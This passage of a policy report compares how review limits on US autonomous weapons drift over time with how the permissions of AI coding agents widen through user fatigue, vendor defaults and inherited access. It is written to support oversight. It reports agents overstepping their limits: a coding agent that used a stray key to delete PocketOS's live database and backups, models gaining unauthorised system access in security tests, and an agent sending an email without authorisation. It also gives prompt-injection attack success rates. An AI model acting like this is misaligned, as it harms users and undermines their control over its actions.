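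The 2012 wording was firmer. It required a regression test, which means rerunning earlier tests to see whether an update has broken anything, and specified that each new or revised state "shall undergo" further testing. The 2023 wording replaces the regression test with the "best-available" methods and leaves the testing of new states to the direction of the Pentagon's operational testing office. That office may soon have less capacity for this work, because the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

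The 2023 text is stricter in another respect, because it requires monitoring for changes in the "operational environment" as well as in the design, a rule the 2012 directive lacked. If testers had approved a munition for open desert and the Army then sent it to a city, officials would have to consider new tests even if nobody had changed the software.

Even diligent testers can miss a small change. Suppose they show the recognition software 500 objects that it should ignore, and it wrongly accepts 10. If an update raises the error rate by a tenth, they should expect about 11 errors on the next test, and chance could easily account for the extra one. After ten such updates, they should expect about 26 errors. Compared with the original 10, that would be good reason to think the software had got worse. But a tester who compared it only with the previous version, which should make about 24 errors,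 might see nothing worth reporting. The directive says that updates must not have "degraded" critical safety features, but it doesn't say which earlier version to measure them against.

### What sends a weapon back to senior officials

The 2023 directive does choose a baseline for senior review. It added a rule for autonomous weapons that officials have already approved and engineers have since modified. A new review is necessary if any of the following "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon:

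- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which people intend to use it
- the targets they intend it for
- the countermeasures they expect an enemy to use.

The modified weapon must go through both stages of senior review again only if the difference also puts it outside the scope of what officials approved.

The baseline for measuring changes matters. Suppose officials approve a munition that searches 100 square kilometres, and each new version may search up to 10 percent more without a new review. If that means 10 percent more than the previous version, the area can grow to 110 square kilometres, then 121, and reach 259 after ten updates without any of them breaking the rule. If it means 10 percent more than the first approved version, the limit stays at 110 square kilometres however many updates there are.

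The American rule is of the second kind, though it sets no percentage. It protects against drift by comparing a modified weapon with "what was previously approved in the senior review", so a series of small updates should not be able to move the limit.

It has gaps, though, because a new senior review moves the baseline. If officials later approve 150 square kilometres, they will judge subsequent versions against that figure. They will at least have seen that change, but the directive does not require them to consider the total change since the first approval.

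A fixed baseline also doesn't stop small changes of different kinds from adding up. Suppose a new version searches an area 10 percent larger than the approved one, for 10 percent longer, with software that wrongly accepts 10 percent more of the objects it sees. The expected number of wrong matches rises by about 33 percent. If the new environment also holds 10 percent more objects that the weapon could mistake for targets, the rise is about 46 percent. The directive lists algorithms, environments and other factors separately, and has no rule for cases where each differs a little.

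The original approval might also be very broad. If officials approved searches of up to 1,000 square kilometres, a munition's search area could grow tenfold from an initial 100 and still be within the approved limit. Programme managers therefore have a reason to request a broader approval than they initially need, to avoid a second review.

### Weapons with no senior review to compare with

The fixed baseline exists only for a weapon that has been through senior review, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. If a homing missile's acquisition basket grows by 10 percent with each new version, after ten versions it will be 2.59 times its original size, and there may never have been a senior review to compare it with. Lawyers and testers would still examine the missile, but senior officials would see it only if somebody concluded that it had become an autonomous weapon.

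That conclusion depends on how crews use the missile, not on how much it has changed, so the missile can remain semi-autonomous as it changes. Many of the weapons in this history are like this, so the rule that deals best with gradual change does not apply to them.

The directive still requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to make sure that programmes document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. A later reviewer could use those documents as a rough baseline. But programmes can document an exemption without measuring how much discretion the weapon has, and the directive does not expressly require a new document after each update.

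### Who decides that a change is substantial

The directive gives no threshold or examples for "substantially". The military department or agency that owns the weapon submits it for review, so in practice a review happens only if its staff decide the change is big enough. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise them, but only if they ask. Staff who believe an update is minor have no reason to ask, and they usually want to get the update into service.

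Software makes the judgement harder. Engineers might retrain a munition's recognition software on new pictures of the same type of launcher. The target class and most of the code stay the same, but the software may now accept different objects. Whether its "algorithms" substantially differ depends on whether that term covers only the method or also what the software has learned. Updates to target libraries raise a similar problem. Adding one more enemy radar to a list of 40 looks like routine maintenance, and so does adding the next, but the changes are no longer routine if the library eventually includes radars used at civilian airports.

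The directive also encourages frequent updates. Before fielding, officials must confirm that people can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and testers must confirm that its algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". These requirements make sense because a slow correction leaves a dangerous version in use. But a team that can correct a fault overnight can also widen the weapon's search just as quickly, and may do both in the same update.

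The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would tighten this part of the process by requiring a new review whenever a modified weapon "materially" differs from the approved one. That word is no more precise than "substantially", but the bill drops the further condition that the weapon must fall outside the scope of the earlier approval, so a broad first approval would exempt fewer later changes from review.

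Schiff's bill would also extend advance review to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to choose or recommend targets and can operate autonomously, whether or not their users intend them to. More of these weapons would then have a baseline. The bill would prohibit a weapon from widening its own limits on targets, area or time without explicit human authorisation.

### Changes made by commanders

Combatant commanders must keep exempt weapons within the terms of their exemption and use every weapon consistently with its design, testing, training and approval.

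This duty is clear enough when a unit loads software that lets a piloted drone find and attack targets by itself, but less clear when only the operators' instructions change. Some weapons, such as the Altius drones that Just Security describes, may be semi-autonomous only because of how their users operate them. A commander can widen such a weapon's discretion just by telling its operators to stop approving each target. That instruction ought to trigger a senior review, because the weapon now operates autonomously. But the review depends on a report from the same chain of command that wanted the change, probably in the middle of a war.

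### Waivers for urgent need

Both versions of the directive also let senior officials ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 text let the deputy secretary waive the conditions for approval "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review", but the 2023 text has no such exception.

The 2023 waiver probably doesn't permit skipping legal review. It covers only the approvals by senior officials and the section that sets out what they must verify. The duty to carry out legal reviews and the general testing rules are elsewhere in the directive, and the waiver clause doesn't mention them. But the deputy secretary can now waive the requirement for senior officials to confirm, before development and before fielding, that the lawyers have finished. Without that confirmation, a service could more easily field a weapon in a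 hurry and complete its legal review late.

The 2012 text lists three officials, joined by "and", who may request a waiver, while the 2023 text lists four, joined by "or". If the older "and" meant that the three had to ask together, one official can now make a request that used to require all three. Neither text limits how long a waiver can last.

A waiver also affects later updates. The rule for modified weapons depends on senior officials having approved an earlier version, and a waived weapon has no approved version to compare updates with. On a strict reading, each modified version would therefore need a full senior review or another waiver, but a programme office could easily assume that the first waiver still applied.

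Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about a waiver within 30 days, under a provision in the defence law for fiscal year 2026 that Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe in *The NDAA*. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must give the reasons for the waiver, the weapon and how long officials expect the waiver to last. Basumallik and colleagues recommend a further notice if a waiver runs past its expected end, warning that an open-ended waiver could otherwise continue for years without attracting attention.

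### How many senior reviews there have been

In 2019, seven years after the senior review process began, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In January 2023, when campaigners asked about the past use of the review, the Pentagon said it could not comment on specific weapons.

The 2019 answer has an innocent explanation. Senior review does not apply to early research and experiments, and the most advanced American autonomous weapons were still experimental in 2023. Programmes may also have obtained waivers, or officials may have classed their weapons as semi-autonomous. We cannot tell from the statement which explanation is correct. In any case, no weapon had passed senior review by 2019, so a fixed baseline would have been useless in practice at that time.

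Members of Congress may know much more about the years since, because a law for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports to the defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received waivers. Those reports could show whether the Pentagon has ever sent an approved weapon back for review because it had changed, which would be the best test of the 2023 rule.

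### The audit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the GAO, the auditors who had criticised TASM in 1981, published a report on how the Pentagon follows its own principles for responsible AI. The office that manages training on those principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

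Other work had also fallen behind. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. A council meant to coordinate the plan did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials said other priorities had kept them from organising meetings.

The auditors also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool that uses AI. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying for a weapon that keeps changing, because the duty to retest it in new conditions is of little use if nobody is watching for those conditions.

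The ten audited projects are a small sample of the more than 300 under way. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which the director of the audit called guidance, not rules. The understaffed office does not run senior reviews. But senior reviewers must verify that a weapon with AI is consistent with the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, and officials told the auditors that they needed more access to people who understood the guidelines. A shortage of such people could plausibly make the reviews worse, though the audit did not examine whether it had.

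The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing shortage and to define the council's duties and meeting schedule more clearly. NPR reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

### A defence of the present rules

The best argument for the American system is that senior review was never supposed to catch everything. Testing rules and legal reviews cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, and the testing rules apply however a service buys the weapon. A homing missile with a growing basket therefore gets some scrutiny even without senior review. If three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to approve every software update, they would either delay urgent corrections or approve updates without reading them.

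The 2023 revision also made senior review easier to use. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2012 version had left people unsure whom to approach or how to start. The new version added a flow chart and the working group. For a weapon that will change repeatedly, an approval that sets out a scope is better than no approval, because later reviewers can check the weapon against that scope. Critics may still dislike a process that makes autonomous weapons easier to approve, and Mary Wareham, a campaigner, said that it was "not a policy of self-restraint".

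This defence is persuasive about the design of the system but weaker about the testing of semi-autonomous weapons. Testing is the main safeguard for those weapons, and it has no stated baseline. The Pentagon could improve it without involving more senior officials, by requiring testers to compare every new version with the first one fielded as well as with the one before it.

### Recording what goes wrong

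Reviewers would also need to know how weapons behave after testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed an incident repository in its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished drafting in June 2026. Liang reports that the repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and that the bill would require weapons to record how they selected targets. The bill would also put the existing review process into law, although Basumallik and colleagues note that it does not directly address waivers. The House Armed Services Committee's bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

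Near misses could be especially useful because a searching weapon gives few warnings. If the software marks a bus as a missile launcher and an operator cancels the attack, engineers learn something about the software without anyone dying. Over several versions, the repository could show whether operators were cancelling more attacks, even if each update had passed its tests.

It would work less well for a munition that searches without a data link. Nobody can cancel its attacks, and the explosion may destroy its records. The repository would therefore tend to hold the most information about closely supervised weapons and the least about those with the widest discretion. Designers could reduce the gap by having a munition transmit a short record before it strikes, at least where jamming allows.

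Congress had not enacted the repository provision by the summer. A motion to move towards debating the bill failed in the Senate on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 votes to pass, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

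## How the permissions of AI agents widen

The Senate's proposed incident repository would help reviewers compare what a weapon did with what officials had approved. Reviewers of an AI agent's actions often have no approval document to compare them with. The user may have granted a permission with one keystroke during a task, or the agent's developer may have changed a default setting.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

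A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer. Suppose a programmer asks one to "clean up old branches", meaning separate versions of a project's code that nobody works on any more. Four things determine what the agent can do.

| Source of authority | In the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The task | A request that doesn't say whose branches, or whether copies on the shared server count | The user, in ordinary language |
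| Tools and credentials | A command line, and a login that can delete branches on the shared server | The user or employer, often long before the task |
| Approval prompts | A pause before each deletion, when the user says yes or no | The vendor's default, unless somebody changes it |
| Automatic approval | A standing rule that lets certain commands through, or a second model that checks each command | The user, employer or vendor |

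An agent's permission scope is the set of actions it may take, and tools and data it may use, without asking. The scope can be much smaller than the agent's access. For example, an agent whose login can delete every branch has a narrow scope if it must ask before each deletion. If the user turns off the prompts, the scope grows to match the access, even though the login has not changed.

The wording of the task should narrow the scope again, but nothing enforces a limit that the user left out. The example is adapted from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the company's internal log of its coding agent's misbehaviour. In one case, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on the shared server.

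Users have little choice about how an agent asks for permission. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users often or to rely on automatic review that users could hardly inspect or adjust. For example, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that its permission settings covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions.

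### Users who stop checking each step

An AI agent's permissions can widen because users grant more, a vendor changes a default, an old grant is used for a new task, or the agent goes beyond what anyone granted. These are similar to the four ways a weapon's limit can move. The best measurements are of users granting more.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. The first covers whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The second is a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. This sample covers more kinds of work but doesn't show how one action led to the next. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude classify them.

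Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

Anthropic thinks the gradual rise reflects steadily growing trust, but some of it may have other causes. Claude Code asked about every action by default, so new users who disliked the prompts first had to find the setting for automatic approval, as the company acknowledges. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February, a user had to average about five a day, and people who use an agent that heavily may have wanted automatic approval from the start. The published curve doesn't show how many individuals changed their habits.

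Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with about 10 sessions did so in 5 percent of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that the more experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and intervening, and hadn't necessarily given up oversight. That is plausible, since somebody who approves every step has little reason to interrupt.

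It is less clear that watching protects people as well as approving did. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Most of these users were probably trying to get better work out of the agent, and the categories don't show how often somebody stopped something harmful. Users also interrupt only after the agent has started. They can still undo a bad edit at that point, but they can't react in time to stop a deletion that takes a second.

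Very long turns are harder to watch. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 in early January. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined. Turn length didn't jump when Anthropic released new models during the earlier growth, which suggests that people were giving existing models more to do. But the records don't show whether the user was at the screen, so the user may have watched all of a 45-minute turn or none of it.

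People may also intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent also provides some oversight by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Research from the second half of 2026 gives more reason to doubt that users are paying attention to permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. One interviewee described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. The participants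 were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may not like to admit carelessness, so the true shares could well be higher.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of a settled preference. Some proposed systems would learn from a user's past answers and stop asking questions whose answers they can predict. Such a system could treat a tired user's repeated approvals as consent.

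Writing rules in advance might work better, because users can think about them before they are tired. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

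The standing rules did worst. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than approval of each action did, and 14.5 points less than the model did. The main reason was that participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", which postponed the decision until the agent was at work, and then they usually said yes. In that group, about 60 percent of the unwanted actions (148) went ahead. Participants had personally approved 133 of these, and rules set to "allow" let through the other 15.

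### When the vendor changes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode for users tired of approving actions. In this mode, software handles most approvals. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because these actions are harmless or fairly easy to reverse. A second model, called a classifier, checks riskier actions such as shell commands. It first judges each one quickly, leaning towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the result.

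When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it pointed out that users were already accepting 93 percent of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because a perfectly careful user would also accept 93 out of 100 prompts if those 93 concerned harmless commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so repeated prompts seem to have made them less attentive. The testers knew that nothing of their own was at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be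 at work, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between testers and auto mode.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other apps. Users who had set a different default kept it. By then many users had already widened the agent's permissions themselves. Users had come to approve 97 percent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In June, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, before auto mode existed an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, had built a substitute that automatically approved about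 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

The new default therefore narrowed the agent's permissions for users who had bypassed every check, but widened them for users who had read each prompt. The first version let through 17 percent of a set of real actions that had gone further than users wanted, though this rate is rough because the set had only 52 actions. Anthropic called the change to this version "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

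Anthropic's main test was whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a sensible way to choose between the two settings, but it compares auto mode with users' existing habits rather than with an error rate fixed in advance. The more carelessly users approved prompts out of fatigue, the safer auto mode would look. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption, and it advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25 percent more code changes.

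Outside researchers found a weakness that the experiment with dangerous commands couldn't reveal. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents jobs such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files, then recorded which actions the agents' automatic checkers approved. An action was out of scope if it affected anything not on the benchmark's list of permitted targets, such as a colleague's files.

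| Agent | Out-of-scope actions proposed | Share the checker approved | Share approved on a recheck with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 24 | 54 percent | 8 percent |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 84 | 93 percent | 20–26 percent |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 35 | 80 percent | 20 percent |

The two studies tested different abilities, so the high approval rates don't contradict Anthropic's 89 percent. Anthropic's testers saw commands whose danger was clear from the commands themselves. Deleting an old file is an ordinary command, and whether it is acceptable depends on whose file it is and what the user meant. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke. It seems harsh to blame a checker for not enforcing an unwritten rule, and stronger models didn't reliably do better. But users of an automatic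 checker may well assume that it checks actions against what they meant.

The agents also proposed more out-of-scope actions when requests were less specific. They almost never proposed one when the request named its target. When requests gave only a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my", 31 to 75 percent of them led to at least one out-of-scope action, depending on the agent.

### Old access and new tasks

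An agent's permissions can also widen without anybody changing a setting. A company may give an employee access for one project and never remove it, and an agent that later works under the employee's login can use all of it. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with the security company Cyera, covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. It found that 96 percent of the permissions went unused over 90 days, and that 31 percent of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

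The 96 percent headline figure exaggerates what an agent would typically gain. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) explains that in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, so much of the 96 percent comes from accounts that people never opened. Workers who were active in an application used 17 percent of their permissions in it. The remaining 83 percent is probably a better guide to the unused access an agent would inherit from an active user.

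The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 4 percent of workers used 17 percent of their permissions, and everybody had equally many, only 0.7 percent of all permissions would be in use. For the published overall figure of 4 percent to be right, those workers would need to hold nearly a quarter of all permissions, perhaps because a few busy applications account for a large share. Some unused access is also necessary. An accountant may need some permissions only at year-end, and an engineer may need others only in an emergency.

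Both companies sell products that address the problem they measured. Oso makes permissions software, and its founder writes in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that the company had hoped such figures would help customers tighten their systems. The data come from companies that already invest in managing access, so permissions at other companies may be worse.

More importantly, the study measured people's permissions, not agents'. Oso says that most companies let agents inherit these permissions by default, but gives no figure. A company can avoid this by giving each agent its own account with only the access its task needs. Many apparently don't keep agents and people separate. More than two-thirds of organisations can't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, according to *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*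 (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance press release about an industry survey.

Access granted earlier becomes more dangerous as agents do more than read. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites research from the UK's AI Security Institute that found that tools that take actions rose from 27 to 65 percent of agents' tool use in 16 months.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent had trouble with its credentials and turned to a key that it came across in a file unrelated to its task. The key worked with PocketOS's cloud provider, and the agent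 erased the storage volume that held the live database. The company's founder said the same command also destroyed the backups (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026).

The agent clearly exceeded its task, but it didn't bypass any technical barrier, because the key worked. Somebody had created a key that could delete live data and left it where the agent could read it. The incident is therefore also a case of old access being used for a new purpose. Brinsa objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word doesn't explain how they acquired the power to cause harm. A supervisor would have had nine seconds to notice and interrupt the agent.

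Milder cases are probably much more common. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others as well.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often agents do serious damage in this way. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions are presumably far lower, since these had already been flagged. The comparison between modes is also weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because people chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

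### Permissions that became narrower

Anthropic widened some permissions in Claude Code but narrowed others. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends any standing rule broad enough to let the agent run any code, until the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic also created a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside server. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

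Organisations that deploy agents can set their own limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with three levels of approval. At the lowest level, the agent only proposes changes. At the default level, it may edit files in the user's project folders, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could change its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. If the user selects the highest level, the agent acts without confirmation even in these cases.

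Other restrictions followed incidents. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, in three cases because of a misconfigured test environment, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that, before resuming testing, the company announced tighter containment, more monitoring and new rules for outside testers.

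There is much less evidence that users take permissions back. The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined let people change their settings later, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many users tighten them. Users do say they want firmer limits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent wanted finer control over what it could do.

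Users may gain some of that control just by making clearer requests. Yang and colleagues added a statement to each task that named the permitted environment, the owner and, for most tasks, the software concerned. The checkers then approved far fewer out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers wrote the statements from the benchmark's answer key, while an ordinary user would have to think of the colleague's files before the agent found them.

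## What the weapons record supports about AI agents

A programmer has to think of a colleague's files before an agent finds them, much as a missile crew has to think of merchant ships before firing. Both have approved a description but may not know about every object it covers. If the similarity goes further, agents' permissions may widen for some of the same reasons that weapons' discretion did.

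Few authors have closely compared weapons with AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) briefly traces the practice of having a person authorise consequential actions to the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) takes the idea of "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 had promoted in the weapons debate since 2013, and applies it to driving, medicine and the courts. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses nuclear false alarms as evidence, including one that people exposed by checking one warning system against another.

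Other comparisons, such as CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as a weapon, cover only military uses. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents used to combine intelligence or manage a battle take over the initiative and interpretation that weapons rules expect people to keep. None of these works appears to use the history of homing weapons to predict how ordinary agents' permissions will change. That inference is this report's own, and outside critics have not yet examined it.

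### An argument from one field to the other

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In both fields, people delegate by description.
2. Asking a person is costly.
3. Wider discretion brings gains at once, while its harms are rare and delayed.
4. Therefore limits tend to move outward unless something holds them in place.

A limit defined by a description can shift without anyone rewriting it, as when a crew fires the same missile on an older sighting. People have a reason to let it shift because asking for approval takes effort and the gains from not asking come quickly. The argument also assumes that people who set limits respond mostly to events they see themselves.

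People in both fields often delegate by description, but not always. Harpy's crew approves a type of radar, while the operator of a laser-guided Brimstone picks out one vehicle. The usual permission systems for agents tend to work by description. OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account held with another, grants permission for kinds of action. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains, it can allow an agent to make transfers but can't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob.

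Asking a person for approval is burdensome in both fields. A drone needs a working radio link and several people, while a coding agent needs a few seconds of one person's attention, which declines over time. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, which is that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to agents and argue that overseeing them wears down the skills that oversight needs. Some of their evidence is only loosely related to agents, such as a study of people writing essays with a chatbot.

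The burden of asking a person also depends on the question. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests. The gap may partly reflect closer attention to plans, but plans may also need more correction than commands do. Even so, a vendor can probably make an agent's questions easier to answer well, which wouldn't help a weapon whose communications link is jammed.

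The premise about gains and harms should be that whoever widens a limit usually sees the benefit, but either seldom sees the harm or leaves somebody else to bear it. The gains are real, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) even expects military leaders to conclude "inevitably" that faster and perhaps cheaper AI should replace human operators, though the withdrawals of TASM and Brimstone's radar mode count against "inevitably". The harms aren't always rare or delayed. About one missile in 17 hit a neutral ship in the simulation of TASM, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

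Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping an approval saves ten seconds, and that one unapproved action in 20,000 destroys something that takes 100 hours to rebuild. A user whose agent takes 5,000 unapproved actions a year saves about 14 hours but loses 25 on average, so skipping approvals wastes more time than it saves. Yet about 78 percent of such users will have no accident that year. Since they saved 14 hours and lost nothing, they may reasonably decide that the approval prompts were a waste of time.

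The conclusion is harder to test, because its defenders can use "unless something holds them" to explain away any counterexample. When a limit narrows, as TASM's did, they can always find something that caused it. To be testable, the claim must predict that limits without a fixed ceiling, an expiry date or an outside reviewer will widen more often than they narrow. Anthropic's figures show users adding standing permissions, but not how many they later remove.

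### Where the two fields differ

An agent takes far more actions than a missile, so people can learn from its errors faster. The single user in the invented example will probably learn nothing in a year, but a vendor with 10,000 such users would see about 2,500 accidents. Agents also leave logs, while a munition often destroys its own. People therefore have a better chance of correcting agents' limits, if somebody collects and labels the errors. Anthropic's set of real overreach cases was small because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to catch and label it.

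People can also undo many of an agent's actions, such as a bad edit to a project file. That justifies wider permissions for edits than for strikes, but not for everything an agent does. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database, and nobody can unsend an email. In a study of students using a general-purpose agent, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found almost universal regret after the agent sent an email without authorisation. Watching the agent work had not been enough to stop it from sending the email.

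An AI agent can stop to ask a question and wait overnight for the answer, while a munition in flight can wait only until its fuel runs out. Agents therefore need wide discretion less than munitions do, and limits on it interfere less with their work.

Jamming is the best-documented reason that weapons gained more discretion, but enemies don't jam an agent's link to its user. They plant instructions in web pages or files for the agent to read, which is more like using a decoy. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, researchers tried 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against Anthropic's newer models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about 6 percent succeeded with an automatic reviewer in place and 19 percent when the model had full access. A serious weakness in the analogy is that jamming gives an army a reason to take people out of a decision, whereas planted instructions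 give a company a reason to add checks.

The open-ended tasks given to AI agents are a reason to expect worse problems than the weapons record suggests. SIPRI points out that older autonomous systems were fairly predictable because they followed a known set of rules. A seeker built to find radars won't attack a lorry that emits nothing, however long it searches. But an agent told to repair a program may look for a password, start a server or write to a colleague. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with authorised actions that give an agent a new resource nobody considered when setting its permissions, a problem with no real counterpart in homing weapons.

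An agent's abilities can also change with each new model while its permissions stay the same. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but it may also be able to do more damage before anyone notices. Both possibilities are reasons to keep reviewing permissions after granting them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that fixed permissions suit agents badly, because the risks and the grounds for trusting an agent can change while it works. It adds that companies have long given employees broad access, but that employees, unlike agents, have professional norms and careers to protect.

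The law slows changes to AI agents less than changes to weapons. Many states have a legal duty to review new weapons, but no similar general duty covers software agents before use. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, but that requirement applies to high-risk systems, which would not usually include an ordinary coding assistant. Vendors can therefore change agents quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a preview on 24 March, and the company began making it the default less than five months later. Anthropic could tighten a default just as quickly, whereas the Pentagon's first directive stood for ten years.

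These differences weaken the forecast more than the case for precautions. When an agent can wait for an answer and nobody is jamming it, people have less reason to widen its permissions than Ukrainian drone makers had, and they lose less by restricting it. The weapons record is therefore a better guide to how limits fail than to how quickly they will loosen.

### A failing test and a shared database

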